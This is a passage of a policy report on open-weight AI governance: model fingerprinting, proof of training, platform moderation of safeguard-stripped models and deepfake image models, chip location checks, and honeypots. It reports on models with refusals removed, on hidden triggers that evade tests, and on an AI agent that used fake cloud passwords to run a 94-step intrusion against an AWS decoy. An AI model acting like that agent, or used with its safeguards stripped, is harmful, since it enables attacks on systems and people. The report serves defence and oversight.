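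The correlation is suggestive, but it is not the probability that Huawei copied the model. Interpreting it requires knowing how often independently trained models of similar design score that high. *FNF* found that one widely used similarity measure gave high scores to clearly unrelated models.

An accuser can also deliberately produce a false match. *SELF* (2025) raised the apparent similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95% just by choosing the test inputs. An independent party should therefore choose the inputs, or at least repeat the test with new ones.

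A method that picks the closest match may also name an innocent developer if the true source is not among the candidates. *DistDNA* (2026) recommends that anyone making an accusation with serious consequences support it with documents or evidence from the weights as well as similar answers, state how uncertain the result is, and give the accused a way to contest it. These protections matter most for small open-source developers, who may be unable to afford a legal dispute even if they are innocent.

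### Proof of training

With the methods described so far, outsiders try to reconstruct a model's history. With proof of training, the developer would provide cryptographic evidence of how it made the model. Many proof-of-training systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a claim without seeing the private information behind it. A developer might prove that it had left certain documents out of the training data, or had applied a particular safety method, without revealing the rest of the data.

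Such a proof takes far longer to produce than to check. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop could check a proof covering 10,000 steps in about an eighth of a second. Producing the proof took about 17 seconds for each step of light fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens, or 31 seconds with a larger set of adjustable weights. At 17 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take almost two days.

Proving a pretraining run would take far longer. The *Deep Ignorance* models were each trained on 550 billion tokens, or about 270 million steps of that size. At the same speed, one machine would need more than 140 years to produce the proof. Many machines could share the work, but the total computing time would be greater than this estimate, because full training changes all the weights and takes roughly ten times as much proving per step.

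Even proving that a model produced a particular answer is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured a speed of 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor, for a model with about one ten-thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids much of the computation by certifying the outcome of training instead of every step. The computation it needs does not grow with the length of training, and it handled models about 100 times larger than earlier systems had. But a certificate about the finished model does not show what happened during training, so it would not prove that the developer had left out hazardous documents.

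Even a complete proof of training that took little compute would cover only the version the developer certified. A hospital could use it to check that its download was the filtered model it expected. But someone who fine-tuned the model on the material that had been filtered out would not offer a proof for the result. Casper and colleagues expect proof of training to help safety only in niche applications.

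### What recognition is good for

Research is probably the best use of methods for recognising related models, because most people whose models are studied have no reason to hide where those models came from. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, a map of its descendants shows which other models need checking and whose users need a warning. The map is still useful if it is incomplete and has some errors.

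Recognising copies also helps to enforce rules against people who operate in public. A developer can show that a company is breaking its licence, and a hosting platform can look for renamed copies of a model it has removed. For these purposes, a fingerprint that survives ordinary fine-tuning may be enough, since many offenders will not have the skill or patience to remove it.

Watermarking is much less useful for identifying criminals. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model normally gets the same file, so a watermark in a phishing email might show that GLM-5.3 wrote it, but not which of the model's hundreds of thousands of downloads the sender used. During a staged release, a developer could give each vetted researcher a differently marked copy, which might reveal who leaked the weights. Zhao and colleagues found that text marked with one key rarely triggered the detector for another,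 so this seems feasible, though fine-tuning the leaked copy could remove the mark.

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence of a text's origin, because the text might come from a person, a fine-tuned model or one of the many models that never had a watermark. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in any of the model documentation they surveyed.

These marks also don't stop a model from running or block requests. They might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but an anonymous attacker has little to fear from an investigator who can identify only the model. Fingerprints are still worth adding because it takes about a minute to mark a model that took months to train. Before release, the developer could also register the secret prompts with a trusted third party so that nobody can later accuse the developer of inventing them.

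## What can model-hosting platforms monitor and remove?

A developer cannot recall weights it has published, but many people download them from a few websites that can remove the files. The largest, Hugging Face, held 3,273,389 public models on 26 November 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart, and some hubs, such as Civitai, specialize in image models.

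A platform can see the files people upload, the descriptions they write, the accounts they use and how often others download each model. Because it stores the weights, it can also run a model to see how the model behaves. The platform can hide a model from search, require users to accept conditions before downloading it, delete it or close the uploader's account.

A hosting platform cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. Its download count is only a rough guide to how many people have a copy, since one person may download a file ten times and another may pass it on to hundreds.

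### Where Hugging Face draws the line

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* in the newsletter Transformer (2026). That is about one in every 500 models on the site.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, gives a more detailed count. Among models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, it identifies 3,471 that someone had stripped of safeguards and 8,164 copies of such models, compressed to run on ordinary computers. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody measured its accuracy. The search also relied heavily on words that suggest a model has been stripped, so it would have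 missed many stripped models that were not labelled that way.

People are also stripping models faster. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 newly stripped models a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

However, the totals are a poor measure of danger. About 41% of the entries had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops and far weaker than GLM-5.3. A stripped copy of a small model from 2024 adds little to what people can already do.

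Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is hard to apply to a stripped model, which will answer questions about hacking along with everything else but may not have been designed for hacking. In early October the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models as "unrestricted". Another developer advertised a version of GLM-5.3 as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. By that description, the model seems to break the policy. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others up.

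A rule based on what a model is designed for mostly affects how uploaders describe their models, because they can rewrite the description and keep the same weights online. A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to evade, but enforcing it would sometimes achieve little. The original versions of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks that testers set them, so deleting a copy of either with its safeguards removed would hardly inconvenience an attacker who can download the original. Removal makes more sense if the original does refuse, or if someone has trained the derivative to be better at attacks. Tse and colleagues note that the Chinese standards body TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to define prohibited uses more clearly.

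Hugging Face can act quickly against files that harm the people who download them. In November it disabled 13 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) on the day a password-stealing campaign appeared, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Investigators can recognise a password stealer from its code, but a model stripped of its safeguards looks like any other set of weights.

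### Sexual images of real people and children

Evidence of actual harm is clearer for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs for image models whose advertised uses the hubs prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947, counting each version and copy separately. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images. The total included 1,105 models advertised for sexual content involving minors and 935 that imitated real people. But 38% of the models involved intellectual property infringement, a much less serious problem, so the total overstates the number of dangerous models.

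Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied images and videos that people make with such models and post on the anonymous forum 4chan. They identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes over 41 days. They attributed more than 40% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos to Wan, both of which have open weights.

About 56% of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with about 5% in earlier studies. Some of this difference may come from where researchers looked, since one site in the earlier research allowed only deepfakes of celebrities. Even so, many of the victims are private individuals.

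The fine-tuned models that forum users shared mostly depicted female celebrities, but a deepfake video typically starts from an ordinary photograph of the victim and needs no model trained on that person. A hub that removed every celebrity model would therefore do little to protect a perpetrator's classmate or former partner. To protect them, it would also have to remove models that people have adapted to undress or sexualise anyone in a photograph.

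### How restrictions on use get lost

Some developers prohibit certain uses of their models, such as surveillance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found use policies on about 21% of the models it examined. These restrictions are usually in a licence or description, not in the weights, so they appear on a modified model's page only if the uploader includes them.

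*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often restrictions disappear. The researchers examined 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories as they stood in October 2025 and identified about a million links between models and the models they came from. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions through up to ten modifications, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging.

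The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, only about an eighth would show one after four steps. Xu and colleagues also found that public information was enough to determine which restrictions applied for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% of those seven steps away. This decline was uneven, and the share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps.

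The losses in the first step probably matter most, because relatively few people download models that are many steps from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of Hugging Face downloads were of models that had been modified two or more times. According to *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), half of the models derived directly from Google's Gemma family lose their licence information in the first step. Restrictions are even less likely to carry over when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that AI-specific licences did so in only 4.2% of such cases.

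Xu and colleagues simulated two remedies. In the first, the platform automatically copies a model's restrictions to its descendants. This made little difference unless enforcement was almost complete, because some families begin with a model that states no terms to copy. In the second, every uploader has to declare which terms apply, and this helped even with moderate enforcement. Python software packages, whose publishers already declare licences and dependencies in machine-readable form, did not show the same steep decline with each step.

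Better records would help companies that want to comply and give a platform clearer grounds for removing a model when somebody breaks its terms. They would not stop criminals, who can ignore recorded restrictions.

A platform can also make people agree to the terms before downloading. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss open-weight model with such a gate, where Hugging Face records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Anyone who gets a copy elsewhere avoids the gate, and the model's Apache licence may not support any restrictions on use, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient*. A gate that requires only agreement also does little to keep out dishonest users. One of the stripped versions of GLM-5.3 that Stokel-Walker found has such a gate.

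### A workable screening procedure

A platform could combine these powers in six steps:

1. **Check the description.** Software searches the name, tags and text for signs that someone has removed safeguards or intends a prohibited use. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 for a similar search. When they checked a sample of 500 models, it had correctly judged whether 92% of them generated images from text, though judging whether a model is harmful is harder.
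2. **Identify the parent model.** The platform can ask the uploader and check the answer by comparing weights. It can then give priority to derivatives of highly capable models.
3. **Test a sample of answers.** The platform gives the derivative and its parent the same harmful requests. If the derivative refuses far fewer of them, someone has probably weakened its safeguards. A short test of hacking ability could also show whether someone has added skills.
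4. **Require identification for risky files with legitimate uses.** A security tester could still download a stripped model, but not anonymously.
5. **Remove prohibited models.** The platform should tell the uploader why and allow an appeal. A model made for child abuse images should go at once, with any appeal afterwards.
6. **Notify other platforms.** They need the file's checksum to find exact copies, and the test results to help them judge modified ones. Faisal reports that after Hugging Face disabled five models containing malicious code, one was still available from Ollama, another popular source of models.

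### What screening would cost and miss

Suppose a platform tests 1,000 uploads a day, and each test takes half an hour on one accelerator (a processor built for AI) that rents for $3 an hour. The computing would cost:

**1,000 × 0.5 × $3 = $1,500 a day**

Staff would also have to check the models the test flagged. At the peak in early 2026, Garcia and colleagues counted 1,077 uploads of stripped models in a month, or about 35 a day. If all 35 were among the 1,000 tested, and the test caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the others, staff would review about 32 stripped models and 19 harmless ones a day. At half an hour each and $60 an hour for staff, this would add about $1,500 a day. The whole programme would cost about $1.1 million a year.

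The platform would still have to choose which uploads to test. Between Xu and colleagues' snapshot and Faisal's count, Hugging Face gained about 1.13 million public models, or roughly 2,800 a day. Testing all of them would raise the computing cost to about $4,200 a day. The largest models would take more than half an hour of accelerator time because they need many accelerators at once, but people upload far fewer of them. Hugging Face should be able to afford this, though a small volunteer-run hub might not.

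A half-hour test would miss a lot. It could not detect missing refusals in a model whose parent never refused, and a few hundred requests might not cover the subject on which a derivative is dangerous. Someone could also train a model to behave well until it receives a secret phrase. Many image-model uploads are small add-ons that do nothing without a base model, so the platform would have to test the two together. It would also have to repeat the test whenever an uploader replaced the files.

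It is especially difficult to check whether a model can produce child abuse images, because in many countries producing them is a crime, even for a test. Without legal permission to run such tests, a platform has to rely on the model's description, sample pictures and any training images it can find.

Uploaders would also adapt. Wang and colleagues found that some already disguise the keywords moderators search for. But those keywords also help users find the models, so disguising them reduces the audience.

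### Is removal worthwhile if copies survive?

Removed models often remain available elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that 41% of the harmful image models had copies on other hubs, and that 12% were still accessible after their original platform had banned them. The day after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, many of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models can, on its own, move the problem to places that are harder to observe and govern.

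Platforms could reduce this problem by acting together. The archive site links to files on other platforms, so if those platforms deleted the same files, many of its links would stop working. A few accounts also do much of the copying. Garcia and colleagues found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies of stripped text models, while at least 1,055 accounts had done the stripping. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. Closing another would do more collateral damage, because stripped models are only a small part of the more than 26,000 it has published.

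Making copies less convenient to obtain could reduce misuse, even if some survive. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees offering stripped models to everyone as different.

Software built on stripped models provides some evidence that convenience matters. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 projects of this kind on GitHub and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. The instructions for 43% of the projects mentioned Ollama, which lets users install a model with one command, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began to accelerate as Ollama matured, months before the surge in newly stripped models. The timing suggests that platforms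 offering easy installation need to take part in any removal effort, though it does not prove that convenience caused the growth.

Losing a free host would matter most for the largest models. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 would take up about 377 gigabytes, so 10,000 downloads would transfer almost 3.8 million gigabytes. If bandwidth cost one cent per gigabyte, a mirror site would pay about $38,000 for these downloads, which Hugging Face offers its users for free. File-sharing networks could spread this cost among users, so removal would slow distribution but not end it.

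Removing stripped models can also hurt people who use them legitimately. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, says most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Woodward agrees that these models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks their benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, favours ways to customise models without removing all their safeguards.

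For hacking models, requiring users to identify themselves is a reasonable compromise because both attackers and defenders can use the same model. This would not stop a verified user from sharing the file, and some honest researchers would object to losing their anonymity. There is no comparable case for keeping models made to produce child abuse images or undress people without their consent.

Giving platforms more power to remove models also turns private companies into censors. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, including one that imitated him singing. Staff justified that removal by citing the licence of another project that the model drew on. Hugging Face at first redacted the record of the takedown request, and restored part of it only after journalists reported on the research. Nvidia's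 purchase of Hugging Face is a further concern because it would give a major chip supplier influence over which models other companies can distribute.

Narrow rules, a public reason for each removal and appeals to someone outside the company would limit a platform's power to remove models. They would also make it harder for a platform to remove one hacking model and leave similar ones up without explanation.

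## Can chips and computing providers enforce limits or detect misuse?

Anyone who wants to use GLM-5.3 has to own suitable chips, rent them, or pay a company that already runs the model. A hosting platform cannot track the weights after someone downloads them, but a computing provider may have that person as a customer for months. Whether the person needs a provider depends largely on how much hardware the model requires.

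### How much hardware a model needs

A model runs at full speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. The memory for the weights is:

**number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the Inkling model has 975 billion parameters. In a common format that uses 2 bytes per parameter, they take up 1,950 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to about 488 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Many data-centre accelerators have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed version needs seven of them. The table shows the same calculation for other open-weight models, at half a byte per parameter.

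| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 accelerators |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 488 GB | 7 accelerators |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 accelerators |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 accelerators |
| A small model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 gaming card |

The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on, so a user might want one or two more. Renting seven accelerators at $3 an hour each would still cost only $21 an hour.

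Someone who doesn't mind waiting may not need accelerators. Inkling uses only 41 billion of its parameters for each token, or about 20.5 gigabytes of compressed weights. A server that reads 200 gigabytes a second from its ordinary memory could therefore produce up to about ten tokens a second. That is far too slow for a company with thousands of customers, but one person could generate almost 300,000 tokens in eight hours.

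Retraining all of a model's weights takes much more hardware than running it. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which for Inkling means 15,600 gigabytes, or 195 accelerators. Light fine-tuning needs far less hardware because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. The $1,200 that Vonk reported for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would buy at most 400 accelerator-hours at $3 each, or eight accelerators for about two days.

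Most people who want to run the largest models at a reasonable speed will therefore rent machines or pay an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers on its own machines. This gives providers some influence, but only for a while. Models small enough to run on a gaming card at home, where nobody supervises their use, have tended to catch up with the frontier within about a year.

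### What providers can check

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates checks on where chips are, who uses them and what they use them for. The paper is about export controls, but the distinction is just as useful for detecting misuse. A provider can usually find out who its customers are, but its ability to find out what they are doing depends on what it sells them.

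An inference provider receives every prompt and produces every answer, so it can apply the same safeguards to an open-weight model as to a closed one. If a customer asks GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital's network, the provider could block the request, review the customer's earlier requests and report the case to the police.

According to Tse and colleagues, once a developer publishes a model's weights, know-your-customer checks and usage monitoring shift to hosting platforms and the companies that deploy the model. They describe these checks as the main remaining controls but do not report how many companies apply them. For example, Z.ai promised in 2026 to verify users of GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions.

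Other hosts have little commercial reason to follow. Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, so a host that refuses requests or asks for a passport may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some customers choose a host because it promises not to keep their prompts. Legal minimum safeguards for all hosts would reduce this pressure within a country, but customers could still use a host abroad.

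A cloud company that rents out whole machines usually knows much less. It can see who is paying, how many accelerators they use, for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally read what is on the machines, and a hospital processing patient records there would not want it to. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, support confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip processes it so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

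A cloud company that can't see the contents of a workload has to judge it by features such as how many accelerators it uses, how long it runs and how much data it transfers. Training a frontier model keeps thousands of accelerators busy for weeks, which is hard to disguise. Removing the safeguards from a published model might mean renting eight accelerators for two days and downloading a few hundred gigabytes. A student adapting the same model to legal documents would look much the same. If every such job triggered a report, most reports would be about legitimate work like the student's.

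Providers can check customers' identities without inspecting what they run. The checks give police a name to investigate after an attack, and may deter people who would misuse a model only if they could stay anonymous. They are less effective against someone who uses stolen documents or buys computing from a reseller that doesn't check identities. But they place little burden on honest customers, so they are easier to justify than reading everyone's prompts.

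A US rule is a precedent for making computing providers investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres have to check who owns or controls their customers. A data centre that begins supplying such a company after buying the chips also needs a licence.

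The rule is aimed at companies that train or run advanced models on a large scale, and its threshold is much too high to catch most misuse. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the calculation is:

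**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

Inkling can run on seven accelerators, less than 1% of this. A rule meant to catch misuse would need a threshold below ten accelerators, so it would apply to many universities, start-ups and hobbyists. At that threshold, a government could reasonably ask for proof of identity, but could hardly ask for every customer to be investigated.

### Weights that do not work on their own

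A developer could avoid relying on other companies by publishing a model that runs only with the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this, each of which could be a step in a staged release.

One approach is to split the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, between the user's machine and the developer's server. For every token, the user's machine sends its intermediate results to the server and waits for a reply. The developer can then refuse to serve someone, and the layers that user has downloaded are of little use without the rest.

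Waiting for data to travel between machines makes a divided model slow. If each token requires a 50-millisecond round trip, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds longer than on one machine. The developer also has to keep paying for servers, and pays more if it keeps more of the model on them.

Keeping only a few layers private is cheaper, but an attacker may be able to replace them. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private parts of the small models that researchers have tested. An attacker could also train substitute layers by distillation from the server's replies. Nobody yet knows how much harder this gets as the model grows or the developer withholds more of it. So although large models can be divided, there is no good evidence that this keeps the withheld part of a frontier model secret.

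With hardware locking, the developer gives the user the whole model in encrypted form. An approved chip holds the key in a protected area, or receives it after proving that nobody has altered the chip or its software. The chip then decrypts the weights internally, so the user can run the model but not copy it. The developer could require that a filter run alongside the model, and in principle could stop users from fine-tuning it. This would restore much of the control a developer loses by releasing a model, while still letting users such as hospitals keep their data on their own machines.

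Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking will be useful outside niche applications. It needs specialised, secure hardware that smaller developers may be unable to afford, and every user would need compatible equipment. Tse and colleagues find encrypted weights with on-chip keys promising in concept, but say nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of a frontier model. The user also has the chip and can attack it for as long as they like, and, as with refusals, one successful attack is enough if the attacker shares the result.

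The third method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would publish an encrypted model, but only the developer could encrypt inputs for it. A user would send each prompt to the developer, which could refuse to encrypt harmful ones. The user would then do the heavy calculation on their own machine. In standard versions, the answer is encrypted too, so the user would also need the developer's help to read it.

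Homomorphic encryption is a long way from practical use with large models. Casper and colleagues say that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Inkling is at least 10,000 times larger. Most research on the method aims to keep users' data private, and its use for controlling who can run a model is largely untested.

None of these would be an open release, because users would need the developer's server or approval to run the model. They might lose access if the company closed or changed its mind. Researchers could not freely examine the weights, and businesses could not adapt them without permission. A developer that wants to keep control may find an ordinary closed service simpler, except for customers whose data must stay on their own premises. These methods also would not affect open-weight models that people already have.

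### Checking where a chip is

Controls could also be built into chips, where they would apply regardless of which model someone runs. Most current proposals focus on where chips are, because smugglers keep getting around US export controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The leading method is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so:

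**greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds**

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. An answer from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler could make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but could not make the reply arrive sooner than the signal can travel. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server.

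*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of location verification on Nvidia H100s. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more cautious. They compared these signal checks with satellite positioning, inventory software and several kinds of inspection, and judged that only signal checks and in-person inspections were good enough. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks. Yet CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the cost of signal checks "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that their shortcomings have received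 too little attention. The researchers expect the checks to make smuggling more expensive and produce leads for investigators, with inspectors following up on suspicious chips.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). His account is weaker evidence than a public test would be, because the staff put nothing in writing and Foster co-sponsored the bill. Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool could show which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

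The Chip Security Act, which Foster supports, would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying that nobody has diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The department could choose signal checks or something weaker. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also lists periodic inspections and certifications from American companies that still control their chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

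The House added the bill to its annual defence legislation, along with two others that restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

Even a perfect location check would catch few people who misuse open-weight models. The March text applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so an American could buy chips and use them in the United States without being checked. A criminal in any permitted country could also pass, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without its context, and someone in a prohibited country can rent a chip in a permitted one.

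### Chips that enforce rules

An expiring licence would let a chip's maker or a government act on a problem that a location check can only report. The chip would need a new digital permission at regular intervals, such as every month, and would slow down or stop without it. The maker or government could withhold permission from a stolen or smuggled chip, much as a phone company can disable a stolen phone.

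A more ambitious proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a small secure processor beside the accelerator, inside an enclosure designed to reveal tampering. The processor would check that the accelerator followed an agreed set of rules. For instance, it might confirm that a company had not trained a model above a certain size, without revealing the company's data or weights. The parties could later agree to change the rules. Toner finds the early work intriguing, but says she doesn't know enough about it to have a firm view.

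Either system would struggle to stop misuse because it is hard to tell one model from another. If a chip refused to run any model on a list of dangerous ones, changing a single weight would get a model past the list. If the chip instead ran only approved files, it would block every privately fine-tuned model, including the hospital's and the student's. A better test would have to distinguish stripped models from harmlessly modified ones, which is hard even for a hosting platform with staff to check the results.

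Chips can enforce rules about quantity much more easily, because the number of chips working together and the length of a training run can be measured without knowing what the model is for. This is why Toner thinks such features might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though only after much more technical work. She is pessimistic about using them against terrorists. A frontier training run takes place in buildings that a government can find, and each country would have some reason to keep the system working because it would want to check on the other. A terrorist has no such reason and can spend as long as necessary looking for a way around it.

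### Surveillance, abuse and the chips already sold

How much a control intrudes on privacy depends on what it records. A chip's reply time shows roughly where the chip is but reveals nothing about the prompts it processes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. However, a chip maker might prefer not to discover that a valuable customer is a smuggler. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

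Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that location checks based on reply times do not need a backdoor in the chip. It reports that Nvidia's deeper worry is losing the trust of foreign customers, which could cost it sales. This also matters for the policy because if foreign buyers switched to chips without American controls, the United States would know less about where the world's AI computing was.

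The power to switch chips off is much more dangerous than the power to locate them. A government could refuse to renew chips' licences to pressure an ally in a trade dispute or to shut down a newspaper's servers. A hacker who stole the signing key or blocked renewals might disable thousands of chips at once, including some that hospitals depended on. Courts and independent key-holders could reduce the risk of government abuse, but a control meant to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks should not create a new way to disable their computers.

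Monitoring by inference providers is more intrusive than a location check because software scans what customers write, and staff sometimes read it. Legitimate questions can also look suspicious, as when doctors ask about poisons or security staff ask about attacks. A provider could limit the harm by keeping prompts only briefly and having a person review a case before closing an account or calling the police. Most of the people it monitors will still be honest, since anyone planning a serious attack has good reason to run the model privately.

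Chips already sold limit every proposal in this area. A maker might add location checks to some of them through a software update, but owners can refuse the update or keep the machine offline. Even if only one in a thousand of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips ended up with criminals, those 450 chips could run 64 copies of Inkling, assuming each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the Chip Security Act became law this month and the Commerce Department took the full year it is allowed, the first requirement would arrive in December 2027. If open-weight models keep following closed ones as quickly as they have recently, at least one more generation of dangerous abilities would spread before then.

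Identity checks on customers who rent several accelerators, and abuse monitoring at companies that host the most capable open-weight models, could start much sooner than measures that require new chips. They would be most useful in the first months after a model's release, when few people can run it at home. Governments would therefore have to agree on the rules before the weights are released, because a year later the customers these measures are meant to catch may be running the model on their own gaming cards.

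## How can misuse be detected and answered when nobody controls the model?

When someone misuses a downloaded model on a private machine, investigators have no company records of accounts and prompts to search. They have to look for effects, such as a break-in, a suspicious order for DNA or an unusual cluster of illnesses. These appear later than suspicious prompts would, and investigators often never learn which model the culprit used.

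*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (March 2026), describes the gaps in current monitoring. It draws on three workshops with practitioners and a review of existing research, according to NIST, which published the report. According to RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, Rao, Keller and colleagues think organisations should monitor six things: whether a system works, how it runs, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects.

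A hospital running GLM-5.3 could monitor most of these on its own copy. But large-scale effects come from all the copies together, and nobody has access to every copy. A summary by the consultancy iason lists obstacles including scattered logs, misaligned incentives and the difficulty of tracing the effects of widely distributed models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* adds gaps in standards and data sharing. Open weights make these problems worse, since the person who holds the logs may be using the model to commit a crime.

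### Decoy computers

A decoy computer, or honeypot, looks like a real system but has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who connects to it is scanning or attacking. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoy sensors. AWS set up one sensor as a server that offered tools to AI models, including a tool that appeared to supply cloud passwords.

*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one visitor picked out the password tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions and had tested the fake passwords within ten seconds. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. It also tried five ways of moving test data, changing method whenever one failed (林, 2026, *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*). The visitor worked faster than a person could and adapted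 in ways an ordinary script could not, which is good evidence that it was an AI agent but doesn't reveal which model was running it.

Attempts to exploit flaws in AI software also set off MadPot's decoys about 689,000 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million times in the third. Ordinary scripts may have carried out most of these attacks on AI software, so the figures do not show a ninefold rise in attacks by AI. The median time before such an attack reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, which shows how little time defenders have.

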